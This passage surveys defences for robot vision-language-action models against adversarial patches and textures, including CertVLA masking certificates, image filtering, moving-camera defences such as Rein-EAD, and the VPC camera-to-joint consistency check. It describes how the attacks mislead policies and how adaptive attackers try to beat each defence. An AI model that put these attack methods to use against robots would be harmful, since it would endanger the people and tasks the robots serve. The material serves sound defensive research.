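Suppose mask 5 hides the patch. Then none of the patch's pixels reach the policy for predictions in column 5, so the patch cannot affect them. Every row includes a prediction from column 5, so if $A_i$ agrees with everything in row $i$, it agrees with at least one prediction unaffected by the patch. The test works without knowing which mask hides the patch. CertVLA looks for a row that passes and executes its $A_i$, which comes from an image with only one mask, leaving more of the scene visible.

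The attacker's pattern can't make row 5 fail either, because mask 5 is applied in every image in that row. But row 5 may still fail if the patch lies next to the bowl, because mask 5 then probably hides the bowl as well, and the policy's predictions may vary a good deal from one second mask to another. The attacker can't invalidate the proof, but can still place the patch where the robot is unlikely to get a certificate.

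The argument doesn't depend on how the policy learned its behaviour, so it would apply equally to a small visual trigger for a backdoor. However, the CertVLA paper tests only patches and altered object textures.

### From labels to actions

Certified patch defences began with image classifiers. PatchGuard (2021) worked only with a particular kind of network. PatchCleanser (2022) moved the masking to the image itself, so it worked with any classifier, and introduced the double masks that CertVLA uses. For a classifier, agreement means the same label. A developer can classify a labelled photograph in advance under every pair of masks. If the label is right every time, no patch of the permitted size can change the result for that photograph.

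A robot's developer can't check every image in advance, because the images depend on where the arm moves. CertVLA therefore checks each image as it arrives, when it may already contain a patch. *MRCert* (2026) addresses the similar problem of certifying a classifier's result on an image that already contains a patch.

Actions also need a different notion of agreement, since two predicted movements are almost never identical. Some disagreement is normal, and its size depends on what the masks hide: covering the bowl changes the action more than covering a corner of the table. CertVLA therefore divides the disagreement for each pair of masks by its usual size on clean runs:

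$$z_{i,j}=\frac{d(A_i,\,A_{i,j})}{Q_{i,j}}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two action chunks and $Q_{i,j}$ is a high quantile of that distance for masks $i$ and $j$ when no attacker is present. (A tiny constant prevents division by zero.) The developers use the 95% quantile, so $z_{i,j}=1$ means a disagreement that only one clean case in twenty exceeds. A run then gets its certificate if

$$\text{for every query } t,\ \text{there is some } i\ \text{such that for all } j:\quad z^{(t)}_{i,j}\le\tau$$

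The accepted first mask may differ between queries. If any query has no acceptable row, the whole run loses its certificate, and the robot continues with a fallback action that has no guarantee.

### Setting the threshold on clean runs

A low threshold $\tau$ gives a tight guarantee that few runs obtain, and a high one does the reverse. CertVLA sets it by conformal calibration, a statistical method that chooses a cutoff from past scores and limits how often a new case will exceed it. The score of a whole run is

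$$S=\max_t\ \min_i\ \max_j\ z^{(t)}_{i,j}$$

Reading from the right, this takes the worst disagreement in each row, then the best row at each query, then the query where even the best row was worst. A run passes exactly when $S\le\tau$. With $n$ clean calibration runs and an allowed rejection rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, where

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

With 99 calibration runs and an allowed rejection rate of 10%, $k = 100\times 0.9 = 90$, so $\tau$ is the 90th smallest score. If a new clean run resembles the calibration runs, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 scores, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

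This promise covers only clean runs from the same mix of tasks and conditions, and it holds on average over possible calibration sets. *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), points out the same limits in KnowNo, a planner that uses conformal calibration to decide when to ask a person for help. KnowNo's guarantee doesn't apply to each individual instruction and has to be validated again when conditions change. In CertVLA, poor calibration changes how many runs pass and how tight the bound is, but the certificates of the runs that pass remain valid because the covering argument works for any $\tau$.

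### What the certificate proves

Suppose that a run is certified, and that at every query the patch was within the size limit. Let $\widetilde A_t$ be the action chunk that the robot executed from at query $t$, with accepted first mask $i$, and let $j^*$ be a mask that hid the patch. The theorem then says

$$d\big(\widetilde A_t,\ A^{\text{clean}}_{t,i,j^*}\big)\ \le\ \tau\,Q_{i,j^*}$$

where $A^{\text{clean}}_{t,i,j^*}$ is what the policy predicts from the same position with masks $i$ and $j^*$ on and no patch in the scene.

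That prediction is free of the patch, but it may still be poor, because the two masks may have hidden the object needed for the task. The tolerance is also wider when the masks hide something important, since $Q_{i,j}$ is larger for those pairs. The comparison starts from the robot's current position, so small permitted errors can add up over a run, and the theorem doesn't limit how far the arm can drift from the path it would have taken without an attacker.

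Guaranteeing that the robot finishes its task requires a further assumption, which the developers call dual-mask rollout correctness. The assumption is that every run whose actions all stay this close to patch-free predictions ends in success. The corresponding condition for a classifier is a finite check over pairs of masks on one photograph. For a robot, the condition covers every path the arm might take within the tolerance, so testing can support it but can't establish it. The developers tested how well several policies work under randomly chosen masks. Gao and colleagues, writing two months after CertVLA appeared, list certified robustness over a robot's complete path as an open challenge. CertVLA does certify complete runs, but only its guarantee about the robot's actions is unconditional, and its guarantee of task success depends on this assumption.

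### Results in simulation and on a real arm

CertVLA tested four policies on LIBERO against printed-style patches and against adversarial textures optimised for an object's surface. The table gives averages over the four suites, in percent. "Success" counts every finished task, and "certified" counts only those in which every query passed.

| Policy | Patch: success | Patch: certified | Texture: success | Texture: certified |
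|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, trained on masked images | 94.0 | 82.5 | 70.3 | 56.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0 | 94.0 | 78.0 | 76.8 |
| π0 | 83.5 | 61.8 | 84.0 | 62.5 |
| π0.5 | 90.8 | 76.5 | 94.5 | 88.5 |

These success rates are high for robots under attack, but the averages include some weak results. On Spatial, π0 finished 82% of the patch runs but only 36% with a certificate. On Long, OpenVLA finished 37% of the texture runs and OpenVLA-OFT 40%. Masking is difficult when the texture is on an object the robot must handle, because hiding the attack also hides the object.

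The "certified" column leaves out runs that passed every check but still failed. The number of these runs would be useful to know because they would be the most direct evidence against the assumption that links certificates to success.

The OpenVLA-OFT result is also odd, because every successful patch run was certified. The developers set $\alpha$ to 0.5, which puts the threshold near the middle of the clean scores. Unless many scores are tied, that threshold should reject about half of new clean runs. Yet the certified rate under attack was 94%, so the attacked runs scored far lower than the calibration runs, and the two groups probably differed in more than the presence of a patch. The certificates would still be valid, but the calibration is evidently a poor guide to how often this policy will pass.

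In a small real-robot test, a Piper arm running π0.5 did a pick-and-place task ten times under each condition, with one camera facing the scene and another on its wrist. It succeeded nine times without a patch, four times with a patch, and six times with the patch and CertVLA. Three of those six successes were certified. The difference between four and six successes could easily be chance, so this is weak evidence that CertVLA improves performance on a real robot. The certified rate also fell from 76.5% in simulation to three runs in ten, which suggests that real camera images make the policy less consistent under masks.

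### Does training on masked images help?

It seems reasonable that a policy's outputs would agree more often if it had been trained on images with parts missing. The main results don't settle this, because only OpenVLA had the extra training and the table has no OpenVLA without it for comparison. OpenVLA-OFT reached a higher certified rate without masked training, so not every policy needs it, but OpenVLA-OFT is a stronger model to begin with.

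The masked training may also have improved OpenVLA's performance without attacks. The model succeeded 94% of the time with a patch in view, while Kim and colleagues measured 76.5% for the usual fine-tuned OpenVLA with no attacker. So some of CertVLA's apparent benefit on this model could come from better fine-tuning. A fair test would compare the same policy with and without masked training, on both certified rate and success on clean images.

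π0 has the largest gap between success and certified success, and in the patch tests π0.5 also has a larger gap than either OpenVLA model. Both π models generate actions from random noise, so two predictions may differ even when the masks hide nothing relevant. Masked training might not remove this variation.

### The cost of asking so many times

With $K$ masks, the check needs up to $K$ predictions with one mask applied and $K^2$ with two, so nine masks can require up to 90 model calls for one decision. In CertVLA's experiments, with $P$ fixed at 38 pixels, using more and smaller masks raised certified success for both policies tested and greatly improved OpenVLA-OFT's ordinary success. However, the maximum number of calls grows roughly with the square of $K$.

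The table below applies the covering rule to a 224-pixel image and a 38-pixel patch. The estimated times assume that calls run one after another and take 265 milliseconds each, the time Zhu and colleagues measured for undefended OpenVLA on an RTX 4090 graphics card.

| Masks | Width of each mask | Share of image hidden by one mask | Calls, at most | Time, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 100 pixels | 20% | 90 | 24 seconds |
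| 25 | 75 pixels | 11% | 650 | 3 minutes |
| 64 | 61 pixels | 7% | 4,160 | 18 minutes |

Several things reduce these figures. With nine masks, a search that stops at the first acceptable row could finish after ten calls. Applying masks $i$ and $j$ in either order gives the same image, so only 45 of the 90 images are distinct. A large graphics card can also process several images at once. OpenVLA-OFT needs far less time per action and predicts a chunk of eight actions per call, so its worst case with nine masks would be under ten seconds per chunk.

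Even so, ten seconds is a long delay for a robot. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, which proposes a competing defence, criticises CertVLA's heavy computing load for this reason. At ten control steps per second, the 24-second case is a delay of 240 steps, while a comparison of delay-handling methods that Gao and colleagues describe covers delays of only up to 20 steps. An arm sorting objects on a still table could wait that long, but one working beside people or catching things on a conveyor could not.

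LIBERO doesn't penalise slow decisions, because its simulation pauses while the policy computes. *VLALagBench* (2026) criticises existing benchmarks more generally for offering little insight into how such delays affect success. CertVLA's simulated success rates therefore assume a robot with unlimited time to compute each action.

Zhu and colleagues reduce a similar delay in their own patch defence by running the full check, which takes 5.9 seconds, only once every 20 steps, bringing the average down to 549 milliseconds. CertVLA couldn't reuse an old check like this without losing the guarantee for the steps in between. It could execute longer action chunks, but it would then react later to changes in the scene.

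Work on classifiers has produced certificates that need less computation, but they don't carry over easily to robots. PatchCURE (2024) combined PatchCleanser's double masks with a network like PatchGuard's, in which each feature depends on a small area of the image. It applied the masks to internal features, so the early layers have to run only once. But OpenVLA's encoders mix information from the whole image, so a patch can affect features everywhere. CertMask (2025) makes each prediction with a single mask and certifies a label that appears a set number of times. This method has to count identical predictions, and predicted robot movements generally aren't identical.

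### Compressing or blurring the image

Filtering the whole image takes almost no computation by comparison. JPEG compression discards fine detail and blurring averages neighbouring pixels, so either might spoil an optimised pattern. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested both on OpenVLA. The attacker observes only the first 30 steps of a run, then adds one fixed patch of about 42 by 42 pixels for the rest of it.

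With no defence, the robot failed in 81.0% of attempts, averaged over the four LIBERO suites. The failure rate was 79.2% with JPEG compression at quality 60 and 80.2% with a blur of radius 2. OpenVLA normally fails about a quarter of the time, so a filter that removed the patch's effect would have brought the rate close to that. Wang and colleagues don't describe designing the patch to survive filtering, so an adaptive attacker should do at least as well. They tried only one strength of each filter. A stronger blur might disrupt the patch more, but it would also make a handle or the rim of a bowl harder for the robot to see.

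The failure probably occurs because these patches don't depend on fine detail. The consistency study that criticises CertVLA observed that patches made for OpenVLA look fairly smooth. It also tested local gradient smoothing, which looks for unusually sharp changes between neighbouring pixels, as a detector. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, the method's average scores on seven kinds of OpenVLA patch ranged from 0.38 to 0.93, and it did worse than guessing on three.

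## Moving the camera to look again

Masks and filters work on an image the camera has already taken. A robot that can move its camera can also look again from an angle where the attacker's pattern may have less effect. In *Embodied Active Defense*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to do this. Their method, EAD, pairs a perception model, which combines all the views so far, with a movement policy, which chooses the next one. In *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) extended EAD to longer sequences of views and called the new version Rein-EAD. The two papers share most of their authors, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

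Both versions are hybrid defences, which is presumably why Wang and colleagues gave EAD both of their labels. A new view helps only if the network can combine it with the old one, and the policy selects movements based on what the network has inferred so far.

### One episode, view by view

The main test task is face verification, in which a system decides whether the person in front of the camera matches a reference photo. The attacker wears glasses with a printed pattern, either to pass as someone else (impersonation) or to avoid being recognised (dodging). An impersonation attempt might go like this:

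1. The camera takes a first image, and a pretrained face network turns it into 512 numbers.
2. The perception model forms a provisional belief about the face. The pattern has worked, so the face seems to match the wrong person.
3. The movement policy takes this belief as its input and outputs a rotation, some degrees sideways and some up or down.
4. The camera takes a second image from there. The glasses now look slanted and narrower, and more of one cheek is visible.
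5. The perception model combines the numbers from both images into a revised belief, and the similarity to the wrong person falls.

EAD takes four such steps and Rein-EAD up to 16. In symbols, one step is

$$o_t=A\big(R(s_t,x),\,p;\,s_t\big),\qquad (\hat y_t,b_t)=f_\theta(o_t,b_{t-1}),\qquad a_t\sim\pi_\phi(b_t),\qquad s_{t+1}=s_t+a_t$$

Here $s_t$ is the camera's horizontal and vertical angle, $x$ is the scene, and $R$ renders the image from that angle. The function $A$ adds the patch $p$ in correct perspective. The perception model $f_\theta$ outputs an answer $\hat y_t$ and a belief $b_t$, from which the policy $\pi_\phi$ draws the movement $a_t$. This is a partially observable Markov decision process, meaning that the agent acts without ever seeing the full state of the scene. The last equation greatly simplifies the physics by assuming that every movement is exact and instantaneous and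 that nothing else in the scene changes.

Training adjusts both networks together:

$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,t}\Big[\sum_{p\in\mathcal P_x}L(\hat y_t,y)\Big]$$

where $y$ is the correct answer, $L$ is the loss and $\mathcal P_x$ is the set of patches that fool the ordinary model in scene $x$.

### Why another view can weaken a patch

A printed pattern can't change when the camera moves. If the attacker optimised it for views near the front, it may have little effect from the side, while the real face still belongs to the same person from every angle. So a model that combines several views can give more weight to the evidence that stays consistent.

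Wu and colleagues make a related argument from information theory. They show that, with a suitable loss and unlimited data and model capacity, training leads to a policy that picks the movement expected to remove the most uncertainty:

$$\pi^g=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \big[H(y\mid b_{t-1})-H(y\mid b_{t-1},o_t)\big]$$

$H$ is entropy, which is high when the model finds many answers plausible and zero when it finds only one plausible. A view that shows more of the real face lowers the entropy, and the patch often has less influence in that view. But low entropy means only that the model is confident. A strong patch can make it confident of the wrong answer, leaving little uncertainty to trigger another camera movement.

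The correct labels used in training give some protection against this. Rein-EAD learns by trial and error, and its policy gets a reward for each movement that reduces the error:

$$r_t=L(\hat y_{t-1},y)-\gamma\,L(\hat y_t,y)$$

When these rewards are added up with the discount factor $\gamma$, the middle terms cancel, leaving the first loss minus the discounted last one. The policy can therefore choose a view that doesn't help immediately if it leads to a better final answer. EAD looked only one step ahead and often returned to angles it had already tried. Under the strongest attack on faces, Rein-EAD's failure rate was 11.4% with a reward for lower entropy alone and 7.4% with the reward above. That fits the worry about false confidence, although the difference is small.

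Yang and colleagues also prove that planning over the whole sequence gains at least as much information as the greedy policy. This is true almost by definition, since planning over the whole sequence maximises the total information gained. The theorem doesn't cover an attacker who knows how the camera will move.

### Training patches made in advance

EAD trains on patches of random noise, which avoids the slow search for damaging patches in adversarial training. Training on noise probably teaches the model to rely less on whatever the patch covers. Wu and colleagues point out that enough random patches would eventually include every adversarial one, but that would take far more patches than training could ever use, because a patch covering 10% of a 112-by-112 image has more than 3,700 colour values.

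Rein-EAD uses real adversarial patches but generates them all before training by attacking the pretrained image network. Preparing about 50,000 training examples took 20 minutes on eight graphics cards. The patches don't adapt as the defence improves, so training omits the inner maximisation step of adversarial training. Both versions train the perception model first, on randomly chosen movements, because an untrained one can't usefully guide the policy.

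### Results on faces

The researchers turned photos of celebrities into 3D heads that a simulator can render from any angle. They measured attacks on 100 pairs of people, with a patch covering 8% of the image. The table gives percentages. EoT stands for expectation over transformation, and 3DAdv extends it to real viewpoint changes of up to 15 degrees.

| Defence | Accuracy, no patch | EoT, impersonation | 3DAdv, impersonation | 3DAdv, dodging |
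|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 100 | 89.0 | 98.0 |
| JPEG compression | 90.0 | 100 | 93.0 | 88.0 |
| Adversarial training (DOA) | 79.6 | 89.9 | 89.9 | 95.5 |
| PatchZero, trained on EoT patches | 85.9 | 3.2 | 27.3 | 20.4 |
| EAD | 90.5 | 3.1 | 7.2 | 13.7 |
| Rein-EAD | 89.0 | 1.1 | 7.4 | 13.5 |

Both versions do far better than the other defences against 3DAdv and lose no accuracy on clean faces. Rein-EAD is no better than EAD here, despite taking four times as many steps. The comparison with PatchZero isn't quite fair, since PatchZero had only one image. A more natural comparison would run PatchZero on several views and average the results, but nobody tested this.

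Patch size matters more than the papers suggest. In dodging attacks with 3DAdv, the attack success rate against Rein-EAD rose from 14.6% when the patch covered 10% of the image, the size used in training, to 34.0% when it covered 12%. Both papers describe the rate as staying low when patches grow beyond the training size.

### How much comes from movement, and how much from the model

A camera that moves around could, in principle, simply find an angle from which the patch is invisible. Yang and colleagues limited its range on faces to prevent this, to about 20 degrees sideways and 14 degrees up or down. They then added the parts of the defence one at a time. These are success rates for impersonation attacks, in percent:

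| What the system has | MIM | EoT | 3DAdv | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One view, ordinary model | 100 | 100 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| Random movement, ordinary model | 4.2 | 5.1 | 76.8 | 76.8 |
| Random movement, perception model | 18.1 | 18.6 | 30.8 | 31.1 |
| Learned movement, perception model | 3.1 | 4.1 | 11.3 | 15.6 |
| The same with longer sequences | 2.1 | 3.2 | 12.8 | 6.4 |
| The same with prepared adversarial patches | 2.1 | 1.1 | 7.4 | 4.2 |

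(The undefended rate for 3DAdv is 98% here and 89% in the main results. The impersonation and dodging figures seem to have changed places in one of the tables.)

MIM, which optimises a patch in pixel space without varying the viewpoint, almost stops working when the camera moves at random and an ordinary model combines the views. EoT also almost stops working, evidently because its random transformations don't prepare a patch for a real change of perspective. Defending against only these attacks would therefore need no special training. The recurrent perception model did worse than the ordinary one against both attacks until it also had a learned policy.

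3DAdv is harder to defend against. Random movement alone cuts its success rate by 21 points, adding the perception model cuts it by another 46, and adding the learned policy cuts it by another 19. This split depends on the order in which the parts are added, and no row combines the learned policy with an ordinary model, because the policy needs the perception model's belief. Still, the perception model and learned policy clearly work better together than random movement does with either model. Yang and colleagues also let the same network move at random for longer, and the extra views didn't help.

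### Objects and vehicles

Rein-EAD was also trained to classify 3D scans of everyday objects in 176 categories. Without a defence, patches fooled the classifier in 94% to 100% of cases when the attacker had its weights. With Rein-EAD they succeeded in 3% to 4%, slightly less often than against PatchZero trained on EoT patches (5% to 8%). Here the camera could swing 90 degrees to either side while the patch sat on the front of the object. From the side, such a patch is nearly edge-on or out of sight. Avoiding the patch this way is a good physical defence, but if that explains the low success rate, the result is weaker evidence for the perception model's robustness. The test had no control with random camera movement to separate the effect of changing the view from that of the perception model.

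Results in the driving simulator CARLA were mixed. Wu and colleagues put patches on billboards to make nearby objects disappear from a detector. Without a defence, the patches cut mean average precision from 46.6 to between 30.6 and 34.2, and EAD raised it only to about 39. Yang and colleagues put patches on the sides of vehicles and used a different detector. Average precision with Rein-EAD was 82 to 83 under all four attacks, almost the same as with no patch, while the undefended detector scored 28 to 39. PatchZero scored nearly as well as Rein-EAD on three of the attacks, but only 40.5 against a camouflage pattern that blended into the surroundings. Rein-EAD was tested in new locations but on the same 41 vehicle models used in training, which probably made the task easier.

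Moving the camera can't easily fix some of the remaining failures. Rein-EAD classified a green doll as broccoli from every view when a patch covered its face, because the face was what distinguished it. The system also failed on a half-eaten apple with a patch on it, because the bite had already made the apple's shape unfamiliar.

### An attacker who knows that the camera will move

The attacker in the adaptive tests has the weights of both networks and knows the limits on the camera's movement. The ideal attack would optimise the patch through the entire sequence, including its effect on where the camera goes. That takes a great deal of memory, almost 90 gigabytes for four steps, so the researchers also tried cheaper versions. One averages over random camera movements, another tries to corrupt the belief, and a third tries to make the policy keep the camera still. Success rates on faces,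 in percent:

| Attack | EAD, impersonation | EAD, dodging | Rein-EAD, impersonation | Rein-EAD, dodging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 3DAdv | 7.2 | 13.7 | 7.4 | 13.5 |
| Averaged over random movements | 8.3 | 22.1 | 4.2 | 8.2 |
| Corrupting the belief | 1.0 | 10.1 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Keeping the camera still | 9.4 | 16.8 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Through all four steps | 7.3 | 15.8 | Not run | Not run |

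Recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them made it feasible to attack EAD through the full sequence. This attack did worse than the cruder attack, which averages over random movements. Wu and colleagues suggest that the gradients may have vanished or exploded on the way back through the sequence. If so, the search failed for technical reasons, and a better one might find stronger patches.

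The Rein-EAD columns are more worrying because every adaptive attack did worse than ordinary 3DAdv, which doesn't take the defence into account. The attacker could simply have reused the ordinary patch, so these low numbers suggest weak searches and are not evidence of extra robustness. The attack through the whole sequence is missing because the researchers couldn't extend it to 16 steps. They had run the four-step version on a single consumer graphics card, and an attacker could rent much more computing power. Rein-EAD's apparent advantage over EAD against adaptive attacks may therefore come partly from being harder to attack with the same equipment.

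On the 3D objects, an adaptive attack that averaged over random camera movements worked far better, raising the success rate against Rein-EAD from about 4% to 29%. The other defences did worse, with attack success rates of 45% to 100%. The 29% figure is a minimum, but it is the most informative one in either paper about what a determined attacker could do.

### Computing time and movement time

In a standardised comparison, training took 175 GPU-hours for EAD, 188 for Rein-EAD, 376 for adversarial training and 104 for PatchZero. Yang and colleagues nevertheless describe Rein-EAD as faster to train than EAD. It was faster in the runs they carried out, at roughly 107 GPU-hours against 123, though those runs were on different hardware.

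The Rein-EAD paper reports an inference time of 11.5 milliseconds, nearly all of it for the perception model, and concludes that Rein-EAD is faster than some defences that take 26 milliseconds to clean a single image. The figure is the same for EAD with four steps and Rein-EAD with 16 steps, so it must be the time for one view. Sixteen views would take about 184 milliseconds of computing.

That is still quick compared with CertVLA's masking checks, but it excludes the time needed to move the camera. If a real camera needed half a second to reach each new position and settle, 16 moves would take eight seconds. The camera also has to travel around the object, because turning it on the spot, as a robot's pan-and-tilt head does, changes where the patch appears in the image but hardly changes the angle from which the camera sees it.

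### Patterns made for many views

The defence depends on the attacker's pattern weakening when the viewing angle changes, and newer attacks try to prevent that by wrapping the pattern around a whole object. In *Beyond the Patch*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) compared a flat patch with a textured bottle, both optimised over many viewpoints. They tested them on a simulated gripper with a wrist camera, trained to reach for a soup can. When the camera started within 10 degrees of directly facing the patch, the patch drew the gripper to itself in 73% of attempts and the bottle did so in 78%. Beyond 70 degrees, the rates fell to 11% and 34%. An oblique view therefore helps against both, but much less against the bottle.

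Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Tex3D*, found a similar difference on OpenVLA. Changing the camera angle lowered the failure rate under a flat patch from 100% to 67.4%, but their textured objects still caused failure in at least 80% of attempts. OpenVLA failed 24% of the time without an attack, so the new angle recovered less than half of the performance lost to the flat patch. Neither study tested a camera that chooses its own views, which might do better than an arbitrary change of angle.

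The wrist camera adds a problem because the movements that carry out the task also determine what the camera sees. Lee and colleagues exploited this by optimising the texture to pull the gripper towards the object, which kept the object in view. This attack caused failure in 82% of attempts, compared with 15% for a version that only disturbed the robot's actions, because the policy recovered once the object was out of sight. Looking away can therefore work very well, as long as the attacker doesn't control where the robot looks. On a real Fetch robot, the textured objects made it miss its target in 60% to 77% of trials.

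### From recognising things to controlling a robot

EAD and Rein-EAD output a name, a match or a box around a vehicle. A VLA model outputs movements, for which there is often no single correct answer, so using these methods with one would require changing both the training loss and the measure of uncertainty. The robot would also have to wait for the extra views before acting, or risk acting on a misleading first view. If its only camera is on the wrist, it can't look around freely while the gripper is holding something.

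Moving the camera also creates a safety risk, because the training objective rewards better predictions but doesn't penalise hitting a shelf or a person on the way to a better view. The first patched image influences the first movement, so an attacker might try to steer the camera into an obstacle. The adaptive tests included an attempt to keep the camera still, but none to make it move dangerously.

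Some robot models now choose their own views. *ActiveVLA* (2026) selects viewpoints and zooms in on important regions to reduce occlusion and improve precision. It creates these views from a 3D point cloud, so the camera doesn't have to move, but the views can't show surfaces that the sensors never recorded. *SaPaVe* (2026) combines real camera movement with manipulation. Both address ordinary visual difficulties. There seems to be no published test of either as a defence against patches, or of EAD or Rein-EAD on a VLA model or a physical robot. Such a test would need demonstrations in which the camera and the arm move together, which *SaPaVe* describes as exceptionally scarce.

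## Checking the camera against the robot's joint sensors

A patch on the table can change what the camera records but not where the arm is. Software can use the joint readings to calculate where the gripper should appear in the image, then compare that with where the visual encoder seems to locate it. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, November 2026) bases a defence called VPC on this comparison.

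They got the idea from looking at how patches change the encoder's features. UADA is optimised only to push the robot's actions off course, but it also creates robot-like features at the patch's location, as if a second arm were lying on the table. The patch of Lu and colleagues has a similar effect. Another attack, VLA-Hijack, suppresses the robot's features at the arm's real position. All three attacks shift the location of the most robot-like features away from the actual robot. This fits the suspicion of Xu and colleagues that OpenVLA's encoder has overfitted to the arm's appearance.

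### Where the arm should be and where the encoder finds it

The first step uses no neural network. It takes points on the surfaces of the robot's wrist, palm and gripper from the manufacturer's 3D model, calculates their positions in space from the joint readings, and uses the camera's calibration to calculate where each point should appear in the image. Each of the encoder's image regions $k$ gets $m_k=1$ if at least one point falls inside it and $m_k=0$ otherwise.

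The second step asks which regions look like the robot to the encoder. From 1,000 training images per LIBERO suite, Wang, Xu and Li compute the mean $\mu_R$ and covariance $\Sigma_R$ of the features in robot regions, and the same quantities, $\mu_B$ and $\Sigma_B$, for the background. A new feature vector $z_k$ then has a distance from each group:

$$D_R(z_k)=(z_k-\mu_R)^\top\Sigma_R^{-1}(z_k-\mu_R),\qquad D_B(z_k)=(z_k-\mu_B)^\top\Sigma_B^{-1}(z_k-\mu_B)$$

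The robot-likeness score is the difference between them:

$$R_k=D_B(z_k)-D_R(z_k)$$

It is high when a region's features are far from those typical of the background and close to those typical of the robot. Distance from the robot group alone would be less reliable, because the features of different regions can become quite similar in an encoder's deeper layers.

The third step turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and measures how far the weight lies from the expected position of the arm:

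$$w_k=\frac{\exp(R_k/T)}{\sum_j\exp(R_j/T)},\qquad D_{PV}=\sqrt{\sum_k w_k\min_{j:\,m_j=1}\lVert p_k-p_j\rVert^2}$$

Here $p_k$ is the centre of region $k$, and $T$ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores. If all the weight lies where the arm should be, $D_{PV}$ is zero. If 10% of the weight lies on a patch eight regions away, $D_{PV}$ is $\sqrt{0.1\times 64}$, or about 2.5 regions. The same 10% on a patch beside the arm gives only about 0.3, so the measure is less sensitive to patches near the robot.

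### Blocking the patch inside the encoder

A large $D_{PV}$ reveals an attack but not its location. To find the patch, VPC calculates how strongly each pixel affects $D_{PV}$. A single calculation gives an erratic map, so VPC averages over 16 copies of the image with random noise added. The arm's pixels also strongly affect $D_{PV}$, so VPC excludes the regions where the arm should be and ranks the rest.

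It then blocks the highest-ranked region, recomputes $D_{PV}$, and continues down the list until the value falls below the alarm threshold or the number of blocked regions reaches a limit. Blocking works through the encoder's attention. If $\mathcal H$ is the set of blocked regions, the weight that region $i$ gives to region $j$ becomes

$$P_{ij}=\text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d}+B_{ij}\right),\qquad B_{ij}=\begin{cases}-\infty & j\in\mathcal H\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

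The exponential of $-\infty$ is zero, so no region can take in information from a blocked one in any layer of the encoder. The image itself is unchanged. Wang, Xu and Li describe the blocking only for the visual encoder, so the language model may still receive the blocked regions' own vectors.

VPC is a hybrid defence in a fairly loose sense. The model-based part changes the model's attention but not its weights. The physical part is a second sensor, whose readings the original OpenVLA doesn't take as input. The two parts depend on each other, because the joint readings can't expose a patch without the encoder's features, and VPC has to compare the camera with the joint readings to determine where to mask attention. Unlike most physical defences, VPC doesn't alter the scene or the camera image. It also needs the encoder's features and gradients, which a closed model doesn't expose.

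### How well it detects attacks

The main measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing scores 0.5. The test used 280 clean and 280 attacked images for each attack and suite. It included patch attacks and a "phantom robot" attack, which adds a second, natural-looking arm to the image. The table gives AUROC averaged over the four suites, with a range where an entry covers several patch attacks.

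| Detector | OpenVLA, 7 patch attacks | OpenVLA, phantom robot | π0, 3 patch attacks | π0, phantom robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep kNN (unusual features) | 0.94–0.99 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Feature Squeezing (unstable predictions) | 0.90–0.93 | 0.53 | 0.57–1.00 | 0.62 |
| ARMOR (unusual attention) | 0.83–0.96 | 0.51 | 0.44–0.92 | 0.48 |
| Jedi (image entropy) | 0.93–0.98 | 0.50 | 0.93–0.99 | 0.50 |
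| VPC | 0.99–1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.95 |

VPC's lowest score for any attack in any single suite is 0.911, for the phantom robot on OpenVLA. Its lead over Deep kNN on ordinary patches is small, and on π0 Deep kNN does slightly better. The gap is large for the phantom robot, an attack that Wang, Xu and Li added themselves and that creates exactly the mismatch VPC measures. The attack fairly tests whether detectors depend on a patch looking strange, but a real second arm working nearby might also trigger VPC unless the mask included it. Some baseline figures need checking, because Jedi has identical averages and minimums for two attacks.

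VPC sets a fixed alarm threshold without attack data, using clean training images with random noise patches pasted in, so that fewer than 5% of these images cause an alarm. At that threshold, VPC detected 97.8% of attacked images on OpenVLA and 93.8% on π0, with false alarms on 1.7% and 0.9% of clean images. On OpenVLA's Spatial tasks, the false alarm rate was 2.8%, which could mean six false alarms in a run of 220 steps. These false alarms seem to do little harm, since the success rate on Spatial tasks when there was no attack was 79% with VPC and 78% without it.

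Detection also held up when the lighting and background changed and the detector kept its original settings, with a lowest AUROC of 0.905. Across 50 different patch positions, the lowest AUROC was 0.902, for patches one or two regions from the arm. The results don't cover a sticker on the gripper, which would be a harder case because VPC never blocks regions where it expects the arm.

### Does the robot finish its task?

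Detecting a patch is useful to a robot only if it can then carry on, or at least stop safely. These are success rates in percent, averaged over the four suites from 100 attempts in each:

| Attack | OpenVLA, no defence | OpenVLA, VPC | π0, no defence | π0, VPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0 | 68.0 | 92.0 | 91.8 |
| EDPA | 0.3 | 62.0 | 81.5 | 92.3 |
| UADA | 0.0 | 64.3 | Not run | Not run |
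| Patch of Lu and colleagues | 0.0 | 63.0 | 76.3 | 91.5 |
| VLA-Hijack | 2.0 | 62.3 | 21.3 | 89.3 |
| Phantom robot | 4.0 | 60.3 | 45.3 | 83.0 |

VPC restores most of the lost performance without retraining. The remaining gap is clearest on Spatial, where VPC raises OpenVLA's success rate under EDPA from 0% to 68%, compared with 78% with no attack. OpenVLA's rate on Spatial stays below its no-attack level under all eight attacks. There is no consistent gap on Goal. The π0 results for EDPA and the patch of Lu and colleagues are less impressive than they look, because those patches transferred poorly to π0 even without VPC.

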